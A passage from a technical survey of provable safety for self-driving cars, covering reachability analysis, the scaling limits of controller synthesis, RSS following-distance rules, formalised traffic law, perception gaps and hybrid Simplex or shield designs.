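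In general, as Wang and colleagues explain, V solves a differential equation, and once V has stopped changing with the length of time considered, the equation becomes

min{max over actions of (rate of change of V), ℓ − V} = 0

The action that achieves the maximum is the best one for safety, so the solution includes a controller. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set, because no controller can prevent a failure from any state outside it. In Wang and colleagues' race-track example, the vehicle must stay at or above 0.1 metres per second, so it can't avoid the barrier by stopping and has to turn away in time.

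As in the grid game, adding another driver to the equation changes the maximum over the car's actions into a maximum over the car's actions of the minimum over the other driver's actions. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes this as a pursuit game in which the human's car tries to catch the automated one. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain that the pursuer can react instantly to the other player's choice. Human drivers can't do this, but a guarantee that holds against such a pursuer also holds against anything a real driver might do within the same limits.

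Leung, Schmerling and colleagues tested this approach on a full-size car in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020). Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes in a limited distance, as they might where a motorway entrance and exit overlap. The specification was to avoid a collision whatever the other car did. The researchers computed V in advance from a model of the cars' relative motion and stored it in a table. A controller running 100 times a second followed a planner's trajectory and restricted itself to safe actions whenever the cars came close to an unsafe state.

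Leung and colleagues chose Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which accounts for the automated car's ability to respond if the other car swerves, over predicting everywhere the other car could go and avoiding all of it. Within a few seconds, a car in the next lane could be almost anywhere on the road, so avoiding every possible position would soon leave the automated car nowhere to drive.

In the experiments, the automated car avoided a collision even when the other car drove dangerously on purpose. An earlier version of the study, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018), compared this design with one that switches to the single best evasive action whenever there is danger. The switching controller made the car swerve more violently off the road. The paper acknowledges that guaranteeing absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic.

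More detailed models make V hard to compute exactly. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate V for a car with eight state variables, over a wide range of road grip and track shapes (*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, 2026). The specification was to stay between the track boundaries. They tested the result on a full-size car near the limit of its tyres' grip, first with a professional driver who deliberately approached the boundaries and then with an automated racing controller. The car stayed within the boundaries in every session.

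Sahin and colleagues call their value function "uncertified" because a neural network approximates it, and the approximation may be positive in a state from which the car can't recover. They also measure the margin from the track boundary to the car's centre of gravity, so a car with two wheels outside the track can still count as inside it.

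## Why does synthesis not scale to ordinary traffic?

Nilsson and colleagues needed about 70 hours of computing to build an abstraction for one car following another in a single lane. A busy junction may contain a dozen cars, cyclists and pedestrians, some of them out of sight. Synthesis takes more computation as the specification gets longer, the model gains variables, and the sensors miss more of what is going on. Any one of these can make an exact solution infeasible.

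### Long specifications

The time needed for synthesis from linear temporal logic can grow doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula, roughly as 2^(2ⁿ). This is 256 for n = 3, about 4 billion for n = 5, and a 309-digit number for n = 10.

One exponential comes from tracking which parts of a formula the car still has to fulfil. If the formula has n parts, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. A second exponential arises because there are often several ways to satisfy a formula, and which of them remain possible depends on what other road users do later. The controller therefore has to keep a set of combinations open, and there are up to 2^(2ⁿ) such sets.

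Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. This limit is firmer than the NP-completeness of network verification because it doesn't depend on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP.

Engineers therefore often use a simpler fragment of the logic called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". Apart from conditions on the starting state and on each step, a GR(1) specification has the form

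(G F p₁ and … and G F p_M) → (G F q₁ and … and G F q_N)

If the surroundings keep meeting every assumed condition, the car must keep achieving every goal. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes the solution as three nested fixed-point computations. According to *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016), the computation time grows in proportion to the number of conditions, the number of goals and the square of the number of states, multiplied together.

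*Spectra* (2019), a paper on a specification language, points out that GR(1) covers most of the well-known specification patterns. But GR(1) allows only one "if … then", so every goal depends on every condition. Suppose a shuttle bus must keep reaching the station if pedestrians keep clearing the road, and must keep recharging if the charger keeps becoming free. In GR(1), if one pedestrian never moved, the bus would no longer have to recharge either. GR(1) also has no general way to require that the bus both keeps returning to the station and, from some point on, always runs on time.

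Even for GR(1), S can be enormous. Each true-or-false fact in the model doubles the number of states, so 40 facts give about a trillion states. Time limits add more states. A controller that acts ten times a second needs a counter with about 50 values to enforce a full stop within five seconds, and that counter can multiply the number of states by 50.

### Too many states

In a continuous model, the number of states depends on how finely engineers divide each variable into cells. The table assumes 100 cells per variable and a computer that can visit a billion cells per second.

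| What the model tracks | Variables | Cells | Time to visit each cell once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car's position and heading | 3 | 10⁶ | 1 millisecond |
| One car's position, heading and speed | 4 | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| The same for two cars | 8 | 10¹⁶ | 116 days |
| The same for three cars | 12 | 10²⁴ | 32 million years |

Better programs have made synthesis much faster for small models. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, a 2015 paper, describes a vehicle with three variables patrolling a maze. Building the abstraction took 2.25 seconds and solving the game took 0.54 seconds. An earlier method had needed almost four hours for the abstraction and nine minutes for the game on a similar problem with a simpler specification, though on an older computer.

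Hamilton–Jacobi solvers have also become much faster. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solved a four-variable pursuit game in 16 milliseconds on one graphics processor, fast enough to recompute the safe set while a robot moves. The grid had 31 values per variable, or about 920,000 cells. At the same resolution and speed, a twelve-variable problem would take more than 400 years and need over three million terabytes of memory.

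For larger models, engineers have to narrow the task. *AMYTISS* (Lavaei, Khaled and colleagues, 2020) synthesised a parking controller for a seven-variable model of a BMW 320i, using a tool that spreads the work over many processors. The tool handles only tasks with a time limit. *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm with seven joints, which has 14 variables if each joint has a position and a speed. It calls a direct abstraction of the arm intractable, so it models only the position and velocity of the arm's tip. The arm reached its goal in every simulated trial without the tip entering a forbidden region, but the guarantee doesn't cover collisions by the rest of the arm.

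Symmetry also reduces the number of cells. A car usually needs the same action whenever its position relative to the obstacles and the goal is the same, and *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* (2024) uses this to speed up the search. In the three-car model, measuring everything relative to one car removes three of the twelve variables if the road looks the same everywhere, but this still leaves 10¹⁸ cells.

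Shaping the cells cleverly can't, in general, stop their number from growing exponentially with the number of variables. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025) proved this in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* by treating an abstraction as a lossy compression of the system's possible behaviors. For a given system with n variables and an average squared error D, the number of cells must be at least a constant times D^(−n/2). Halving the typical error, √D, therefore multiplies this minimum by 2ⁿ, which is 8 for three variables and 4,096 for twelve.

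The theorem covers systems without a controller and concerns accuracy averaged over all starting states. A controller may need high accuracy in only a few of those states, so the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient solution to a particular traffic problem.

### What the sensors miss

So far, the controller has always known which state it is in. Now suppose a crate lies in one of two lanes, and fog hides it until the car can no longer brake or change lanes. The car doesn't know which lane is clear, so it has no choice that is safe in both cases. A program that judged each state separately would still call both safe, because each has a clear lane.

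Because the car can't tell some states apart, the synthesis program has to solve the game for sets of states the car might be in, and the controller has to update its set after every observation. Ten states form 1,023 non-empty sets. For a million states, the number of sets has more than 300,000 digits. In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth.

Synthesis tools often assume that measurement errors stay within fixed bounds, as Narendra and colleagues do for their arm, so the program only has to allow for states close to the measured one. This assumption works for a distance that is off by a few centimetres, but not for a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

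### Planning a few seconds at a time

Aasi and colleagues' city controller keeps making new short plans as it drives, a method called *receding-horizon planning*. Narendra and colleagues also use this method when obstacles or goals change during a task. Their program keeps the same grid and recalculates only which cells are safe and which of those the arm can reach its goal from.

The guarantee applies to one request at a time. It lapses if an obstacle moves before the next solution arrives, or if the program finds no certified action. The robot arm then holds its position or stops, which is usually harmless, but a car on a motorway can't simply do the same.

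To extend the guarantee to a whole trip, engineers must ensure that every short plan ends in a state from which the next planning problem has a solution. They could require each plan to end inside a safe set, but computing a safe set for all the surrounding traffic is the computationally demanding problem they were trying to avoid. Planning in short stretches also leaves the number of road users unchanged, so dividing a 10-kilometre route into 200 stretches reduces 10²⁴ cells only to 5 × 10²¹.

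### Splitting the traffic into parts

Engineers can also synthesise a separate controller for each part of a system. Three separate four-variable games have 3 × 10⁸ cells in total, compared with 10²⁴ for the joint game. Because the parts affect one another, each needs a contract with the others. For example, the controller of a following car might assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared, and the controller of the car ahead would guarantee this.

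Such assume–guarantee contracts suit a fleet whose engineers control every car. Human drivers are not bound by them, so in mixed traffic engineers can only assume that those drivers will behave as a contract would require. Contracts can also fail to ensure progress. If two cars meet at a junction and each guarantees that it will eventually go if the other does, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts. Engineers may also fail to find contracts that work, even when a single controller could handle both cars.

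Wang, Sun and Haesaert (2025), in *Unraveling tensor structures in correct-by-design controller synthesis*, show how much splitting a system into parts can save when the parts are independent. Their program stores short lists of numbers for each part and multiplies them, instead of storing a table of every combination. On a laptop, it handled a four-variable problem with 10¹² cells in 130.5 seconds. In another test, with up to nine one-variable systems, it reached 10²⁷ cells. The program calculates a lower bound on the probability of success, so even a good result may allow some failures.

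The method works only if no part influences another and each basic statement in the specification concerns only one part. Ordinary traffic meets neither condition, because drivers react to one another and a statement such as "these two cars are at least a metre apart" concerns both cars.

### Refining only the doubtful cells

Splitting only the "maybe" cells, as Mattila and colleagues do, can save a lot of time in small problems. In one two-variable test, no controller could reach the goal from the starting region. An existing tool, TuLiP, spent 620 seconds dividing the space into fine cells, but neither found a controller nor proved that none existed. The new method took 25 seconds to prove that none existed. But engineers can't reuse its abstraction for other specifications, because the cells are tailored to one.

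This approach helps less as the number of variables grows. The doubtful cells tend to lie along the boundary between states from which the car can win and states from which it can't. In a twelve-variable model, that boundary has eleven dimensions, so covering it at 100 cells per variable still takes about 10²² cells. Each split also produces more cells when there are more variables. Mattila and colleagues halve a cell along every variable, which gives 4 smaller cells for two variables but 4,096 for twelve.

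### Leaving the data out of the game

Much of a driving controller's job is to choose between a few behaviours, such as steering through a bend or changing gear, based on sensor readings with a vast number of possible values. Finkbeiner, Klein and colleagues (2017) designed *Temporal Stream Logic* to leave those values out of the synthesis problem. A specification can include a test such as "obstacle close" and an action such as "brake", but the synthesis program treats both as black boxes. Programmers write the code for them separately, and the synthesised controller must satisfy the specification whatever that code does.

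The program first translates the specification into ordinary temporal logic, where the surroundings can determine the result of every test, even inconsistently. If the controller stores a sensor reading and repeats the same test on it one step later, the result should be the same, but in the translated game it can change. When synthesis fails because of such an inconsistency, the program adds a rule against it and tries again.

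Finkbeiner and colleagues had tried to synthesise driving controllers with existing tools and failed, because such a controller has to process data from more than 20 sensors. With the new logic, they synthesised controllers for a racing simulator in 0.4 to 3.4 seconds each. But they also proved that the logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every specification whether a controller exists. Another of their tests, which involved keeping two counters within range, ran for more than 10,000 seconds without a result.

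The proof also leaves out the physics, which matters more for road safety. It can show that the car brakes whenever "obstacle close" is true, but not that the test becomes true early enough or that the brakes can then stop the car in time.

### Replacing the grid with a neural network

In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) trained a neural network to estimate the Hamilton–Jacobi value V, the smallest safety margin the car will ever have. Training needs no table of correct values, because it adjusts the network until its estimates nearly satisfy the equation for V. The method needs no grid, and the amount of computation depends on how complicated V is. They applied it to a nine-variable problem in which several vehicles avoid one another and a ten-variable problem about a narrow passage.

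*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) calculates a correction for possible errors in these estimates, but the correction is guaranteed only with a certain probability. If engineers pick 10,000 states at random from the corrected safe set, simulate a drive from each, and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.03 per cent of the set is unsafe.

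If any sampled state fails, the original test gives no guarantee for the set, so a few bad estimates can force engineers to discard much of it. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) allows some failures but gives a weaker guarantee. With 10 failures in 10,000 samples, for example, the limit rises to about 0.17 per cent.

These percentages are for states chosen at random, which is not how states arise in traffic. If other drivers often push the car into the unsafe 0.03 per cent, it will crash much more often than one would expect from that figure.

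### Could AI write the proofs?

AI systems can now write long proofs that a separate program checks, but they can't remove the worst-case limits, because Pnueli and Rosner's result applies to every algorithm, including any that an AI system invents. For some specifications, even the smallest correct controller is too large to write down.

Still, ordinary traffic may be much easier than the worst case. For a car approaching a parked obstacle, the formula x − v²/2b gives the safe set for every gap and speed without a grid. In a line of cars, a theorem about two cars can cover every neighbouring pair. If more of traffic has such structure, AI systems could propose formulas for safe sets and write the proofs, saving much of the skilled work now needed for modelling and proof. Engineers wouldn't have to trust the AI system, because the checker would reject a faulty proof.

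Nobody knows whether a crowded junction has a safe set with such a short description. Adding a language model to an existing synthesis method doesn't by itself solve the problem. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still uses a uniform grid, so the number of cells grows as fast as before.

Learning may be more useful for deciding where to search. *Graph Contextual Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Directed Controller Synthesis* (2025) belongs to a line of work in which a program explores outwards from the starting state and stops as soon as it has a valid controller. If an easy solution exists, the program may never have to examine most states. Bad guidance would slow the search, but the controller would still have to meet every requirement.

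A proof checker can't confirm that a theorem accurately describes real traffic. It would accept a valid safety proof that assumes human drivers never brake hard.

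## What must be true of the world for the proof to hold?

Every safety proof for a car has the form "if the world behaves like this, the car will not crash". Engineers don't control many of these conditions, including how other people drive, what the law requires in a given situation, and whether the sensors have picked up everything that matters. If engineers assume very little, the proof covers almost any road, but the car may be too cautious to use. The stronger assumptions that let it drive normally may be false.

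### How big a gap is safe?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, proposes a set of driving rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. The paper doesn't try to prove that the car will never be in one, because on a busy motorway a car may have vehicles on every side and be unable to stop one of them from driving into it. The five rules are not to hit anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on right of way, to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

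To turn the first rule into a distance, suppose the front car is travelling at speed v_f and suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, at b_f. It stops after v_f²/2b_f metres. The rear car is travelling at v_r and takes ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case it accelerates at a during that time, so it covers v_rρ + ½aρ² metres and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at b_r, the weakest braking that its engineers guarantee. The gap has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

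d = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r − v_f²/2b_f

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

For example, if two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the rear car takes 1 second to respond while accelerating at up to 3 metres per second squared, it can cover 31.5 metres before it brakes and reach 33 metres per second. If its guaranteed braking is only 4 metres per second squared, it may need another 136 metres to stop. The front car, braking at up to 8 metres per second squared, can stop in 56 metres, so the gap must be at least 31.5 + 136 − 56, or about 111 metres. If the rear car's guaranteed braking is also 8, its braking distance halves to 68 metres and the required gap falls to about 43.

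The proof that this gap is enough resembles the one for the cartoon car that must not hit a wall. While the gap is larger than d, the car may drive in any way. Once the gap shrinks to d, the car must start braking within ρ seconds and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula ensures that it doesn't hit the car ahead in the meantime, and then the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked version of the proof in KeYmaera X.

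RSS also avoids the explosion in the number of states that makes synthesis slow. The car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest one, so ten vehicles take ten times as much work as one. This works because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

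The formula compares only where the two cars stop, which is a mistake if the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the rear car can brake at 8 metres per second squared but the front car only at 4. The formula then requires no gap, because the rear car stops in a shorter distance. But the rear car is still accelerating when the front car starts to brake, and it gets 9.6 metres closer before their speeds match. The original proof assumes that the front car brakes harder, so it doesn't cover this case. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identified the problem and added a correction. Intel funded the study while its own test cars were using RSS.

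### Too timid or too trusting

At 30 metres per second, a car takes 3.7 seconds to cover 111 metres, nearly twice the rule-of-thumb gap of two seconds. In heavy traffic, other drivers will keep moving into a space that large, and each time the car has to drop back. A gap of 43 metres, or 1.4 seconds, fits traffic much better, but it depends on stronger assumptions about both cars' brakes.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Gap if own braking is at least 4 m/s² | Gap if own braking is at least 8 m/s² |
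|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 111 m | 43 m |
| 10 m/s² | 123 m | 55 m |
| Unlimited | 168 m | 100 m |

If the car keeps a 43-metre gap and the car ahead brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car can hit it at about 13 metres per second, or 48 km/h, even when responding exactly as RSS requires. A limit of 10 is slightly above the acceleration due to gravity, and Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles aren't designed to brake harder than that. But better tyres or brakes allow harder braking, and a car that runs into a fallen boulder stops faster still. Assuming unlimited braking means treating every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally, and they want regulators to set the values.

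A car's own braking is also uncertain. For two cars at 25 metres per second and a response time of half a second, Koopman and colleagues calculated required gaps ranging from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor brakes, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one that can brake very hard. Because no one would tolerate the larger gap on a warm summer day, they suggest dividing the operational design domain into small pieces, such as a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and proving a separate gap for each. Each proof then holds only if the car has correctly recognised which piece it is in. The car can do this only with some probability, since it may not detect a patch of ice until it brakes.

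RSS is not always overly conservative. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules* applied the rules to selected traffic scenarios from a public collection and found that violations were infrequent, so the vehicles mostly kept the required distances already. The result holds only for the braking limits and response times the researchers chose, and assuming weaker guaranteed braking would have produced more violations.

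Caution can make a robot stop altogether among pedestrians, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. *L2B* (2020) describes how, in a dense enough crowd, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or takes a needless detour. For example, a pedestrian who walks at up to 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 3 metres of where they started after two seconds. That circle is 6 metres wide, so two pedestrians are enough to block a street 10 metres wide.

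*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) cites earlier work showing that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's exact path, unless it also models how people and robots cooperate. A dense crowd may contain no gap, but people step aside when someone approaches. Merging into heavy traffic is similar, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it over-cautious to change lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust. But a planner that relies on other drivers to make room must assume that they will, and a proof based on this assumption no longer applies if one of them doesn't.

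Planners can also be less conservative if they assume that other road users obey traffic rules, which excludes a lot of dangerous behaviour. Gressenbuch and Althoff point out in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* that predictions based on this assumption become invalid as soon as someone breaks a rule. They trained neural networks on recorded highway traffic to predict violations. This might give a car some warning, but the predictions are learned estimates and can be wrong.

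### Turning traffic law into formulas

To prove that a car obeys the law, engineers first have to state the law precisely. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues note in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* that traffic rules use vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance", whereas a car's behaviour consists of positions, speeds and accelerations. RSS is one attempt to interpret the legal duty to take reasonable care in those terms.

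Researchers have translated parts of German traffic law into temporal logic by hand. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) covers dual carriageways and tests its formulas on a public dataset. For motorways, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues also had to consult court decisions and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic (*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*). Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later covered junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither (*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*).

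Even a single road marking can need a lot of interpretation. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, took twenty rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. Under one rule, a driver on a road with such a line must not use the oncoming lane when overtaking. People understand without being told that the line separates traffic in opposite directions and that the rule doesn't forbid overtaking in general, but a formula has to include both points.

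Zin and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 translate the 20 rules into code. It translated 15 correctly with a prompt that made it spell out the background first, and 12 with a prompt that gave it worked examples. With only 20 rules, the difference could easily be chance, and newer models may do better. But even occasional mistakes matter, because a proof based on a wrong translation shows only that the car obeys the wrong rule.

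Laws also vary from place to place and change over time, which makes hand-written formulas laborious to maintain. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and trained a language model to label the situations in which each applies. The model found 95 per cent of the correct labels, but about 24 per cent of the labels it assigned were wrong. It could save experts a lot of drafting, but they would still have to check the results before basing a proof on them.

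### When the car has to break a rule

Suppose a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the only way past is over the lane boundary. If the specification requires the car to always stay in its lane and eventually reach its destination, no controller can satisfy it. A human driver would wait for a gap and go round. Engineers could write an exception for this case, but in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) consider listing every combination of rules that might conflict to be often intractable.

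*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents an alternative developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In a *rulebook*, each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit. For hitting a person, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision slows down as much as possible. The rules are ranked, and a worse score on one rule is acceptable only if it allows a better score on a higher-ranked one. A car will cross a double line to avoid an obstacle, because avoiding collisions ranks above obeying lane markings.

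Developers don't have to rank every pair of rules. Suppose a car can either stay in its lane and pass an obstacle with too little clearance, or cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room. If the rulebook doesn't rank clearance against lane keeping, neither option counts as better. If it ranks lane keeping higher, the car stays in its lane and passes too close to the obstacle.

Some rankings raise serious ethical questions. In one example, avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault takes priority over avoiding any others. If the car can't stop, it hits the obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle, even if swerving would hurt fewer people. Censi and colleagues think national regulations should ideally set these priorities, after public debate.

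If every rule has its own rank, Halder and colleagues can combine a plan's scores into a single number that an ordinary optimisation program can minimise. They round each score to a whole number and place the scores side by side, most important first, like the digits of a number. A plan with scores of 0, 9 and 9 then beats one with 1, 0 and 0, because 99 is less than 100.

Rulebooks always produce an answer, because even when every option is bad, at least one has no better alternative. But this weakens the guarantee, because engineers can then prove only that no available plan ranked higher, not that the car never breaks a rule.

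### Missed and hidden objects

The RSS formula uses the distance to the vehicle ahead. If the vision system misses a stationary lorry, the software has no distance to put into the formula, so the car may accelerate towards the lorry without breaking any rule that the software can check. The theorem remains true, because it assumes that the software has the lorry's correct position.

Engineers can handle small measurement errors by adding a margin, as with the perception contracts described earlier. In the 43-metre example, if the measured gap may be 2 metres too large and the measured speed of the car ahead may be 1 metre per second too high, the required gap rises by only about 6 metres, to 49.

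Such a margin does not help when the system misses an object completely. The car could combine several images so that one missed detection matters less, but in the same example, each extra tenth of a second spent waiting for them adds about 4.6 metres to the required gap. A system that misses an odd-looking trailer in one image may also miss it in the next. Koopman and colleagues doubt that repeated measurements in the short time a car has to react can reduce the failure rate to something like one in a billion per hour.

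Researchers have also designed logics for describing perception. Mehdipour and colleagues give an example from one of them: if the system identifies an object as a cyclist with probability above 0.7, it must still do so with probability above 0.6 in each of the next five images. This requirement rules out a detector that keeps changing its answer, but not one that never notices the cyclist. Another logic requires conditions to hold with at least a stated probability, assuming that errors follow a bell curve. That assumption is reasonable for a noisy distance measurement but not for a failure to detect a lorry.

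Hidden objects are easier to deal with than missed ones, because the car can work out which parts of the road are out of view. Engineers can assume a pedestrian is standing just out of sight and may step out at any moment. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared can safely drive at up to 12 metres per second if the nearest hidden spot is 15 metres ahead, because it would travel 6 metres before braking and 9 while braking. At 5 metres from the spot, the limit falls to 5.8 metres per second, and at 1 metre to 1.7, a brisk walking pace.

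Koopman and colleagues warn that treating every parked car this way would cause permanent gridlock. They suggest that the self-driving car should judge the risk from context, for example by slowing to a crawl when a ball rolls into the road. This makes the car usable, but safety then depends on how well it estimates the risk.

The vehicle ahead also hides part of the road. If it swerves around a stationary car, a follower 43 metres behind may not be able to stop. Mehdipour and colleagues note that the follower must either detect vehicles further ahead or assume that the vehicle in front is hiding a stationary obstacle. In the RSS example, that assumption would more than double the required gap.

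A car can check some of its assumptions as it drives. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, describe monitors that compare the motion the car observes with the equations in the model. If the car ahead brakes at 10 metres per second squared and the model allows only 8, the monitor can detect the difference, though by then the gap between the cars may already be too short. The monitor can't detect a lorry that the sensors have missed.

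### How to prove a faulty controller safe

Even when each assumption looks reasonable, the model as a whole can hide a fault in the controller. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a car must stop before a stationary obstacle. No controller can stop for an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car, so the model assumes the obstacle is always far enough away for the car to brake in time. A safety controller checks once a second whether full acceleration would take the car past the obstacle before the next check, and brakes if it would.

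Suppose the car is standing 1 metre from the obstacle, and can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at 3. One second of full acceleration would bring it exactly to the obstacle, so the controller allows the driving software's request to accelerate at 1.8. A second later, the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 metres per second. It needs 0.54 metres to stop, so it will crash.

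Selvaraj and colleagues nevertheless proved in KeYmaera X that this controller is safe. The model reapplies its assumption about the obstacle at every step. After the first second, the obstacle must be at least 0.54 metres ahead, so it can't stay where it was. The theorem is correct, but it covers only futures in which the obstacle keeps moving out of the car's way.

To prevent this, the proof must show both that the car hasn't yet reached the obstacle and that it can always still stop in time. The faulty controller fails this test, but a corrected one that also allows for the braking distance after the next second passes. In this example, the corrected controller would let the car accelerate only if the obstacle were at least 1.67 metres away.

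In a second example, the model assumes that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car further than its current braking distance before the next check. The safety controller then never needs to intervene, and the proof succeeds even if engineers delete it from the model. Deleting a component is a good general test, because if the theorem still holds without it, the proof is no evidence that the component works. Selvaraj and colleagues proved that certain conditions rule out both kinds of mistake, although a model that meets these conditions can still be wrong about brakes, drivers or sensors.

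### The dispute over provably safe cars

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems in general to come with proofs of safety, an approach known as provably safe or guaranteed safe AI. Critics object that proofs are of little use for systems that act in the physical world, among people and institutions that no one can model exactly. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, David Manheim responds with the deliberately limited claim that proofs are feasible for cars, without arguing that they would make AI safe in general. Manheim describes the task as adding provability to a largely solved problem.

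Manheim's proposal has three layers. The software would run on a microkernel, a small operating-system core that engineers have already proved free of certain bugs. A verified safety filter would enforce the RSS rules on the neural network. The sensors would rely on conventional reliability engineering, with known failure rates, error detection and backups. Together, these layers would give a proven limit on the probability that the car causes a crash.

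Manheim agrees with the critics that such a proof depends on a model of the world. It would show only that the car won't crash in some situation if Newtonian physics is correct. In reply to the objection about other people, Manheim argues that a safe driver is one who doesn't cause harm, since nobody can avoid every reckless driver. If somebody maliciously removes a stop sign, we don't blame the driver who fails to stop.

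Manheim later added more assumptions to the essay: that no pedestrian away from a crossing jumps out where the car can't avoid them, that nobody else acts illegally, and that no meteor or lightning strikes the car. These make the claim more accurate but exclude some of the main dangers of city driving. The proof may not cover a child who runs out between parked cars, for example, but parents and regulators will still want to know how often the car hits children.

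The assumptions about the sensor layer are the hardest to defend. Manheim calls estimating engineering reliability a solved problem, which is fair for a camera that stops working but much less convincing for a neural network that fails to detect a pedestrian. Manheim points to research that applies formal methods to perception, but measuring how often these detection failures happen still requires road data.

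Even with these limits, the filter could rule out crashes in which the sensors work, everyone else behaves as the model assumes, and the neural network still chooses a dangerous action. How much safer that makes the car depends on how many of its crashes would otherwise happen this way.

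## How do hybrid designs put proofs around a learned driver?

In a hybrid design, a neural network drives the car within limits backed by a proof. Engineers can leave the network as it is and add a verified supervisor that overrules dangerous actions. Or they can build the proof along with the network, for example by training the network together with a safety certificate. Adding a supervisor is simpler because nobody has to analyse the network, but the supervisor needs a safe alternative ready at every moment.

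### A checked controller in reserve

The basic pattern is the *Simplex architecture*. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, describe it as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline controller, which takes over when the car is close to danger. In a hybrid car, the network is the high-performance controller, and the baseline might only brake in the car's lane. At each step, a monitor uses a model to predict where the network's proposed action would lead from the car's current state. If the baseline could still keep the car safe from there, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, the baseline takes over.

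In the earlier example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second, needs 10 metres to stop and covers a metre between checks. If the gap is 12 metres, the network may keep the car at that speed, because 11 metres will be left at the next check. If the gap is 10.5 metres, only 9.5 would be left, so the baseline brakes now and the car stops half a metre from the obstacle.

Whatever the network proposes, every approved action leads to a state from which the baseline works, so the argument for the cartoon car and its wall applies again. Engineers first need a verified baseline, the set of states from which it works, and a model that matches the real vehicle. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues spent several person-months on a KeYmaera X proof for such a monitor (*Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*). They could use the monitor only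 in simulation because the proof assumed instant steering and the real vehicle's steering was slower.

When the network chooses from a short list of actions, engineers can derive a shield from a safety game like the one solved by hand earlier. The shield stores the permitted actions for every state and substitutes one of them if the network chooses anything else. Engineers can also remove the forbidden actions from the list before the network chooses. Neither method needs a separate baseline, because every state in the safe set has at least one permitted action.

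Building a shield requires solving the game first. A shield leaves progress to the network, so the game needs only an "always" requirement, which is much easier to solve than a full driving specification. But the number of states still grows as fast as it does in synthesis.

### Changing an action as little as possible

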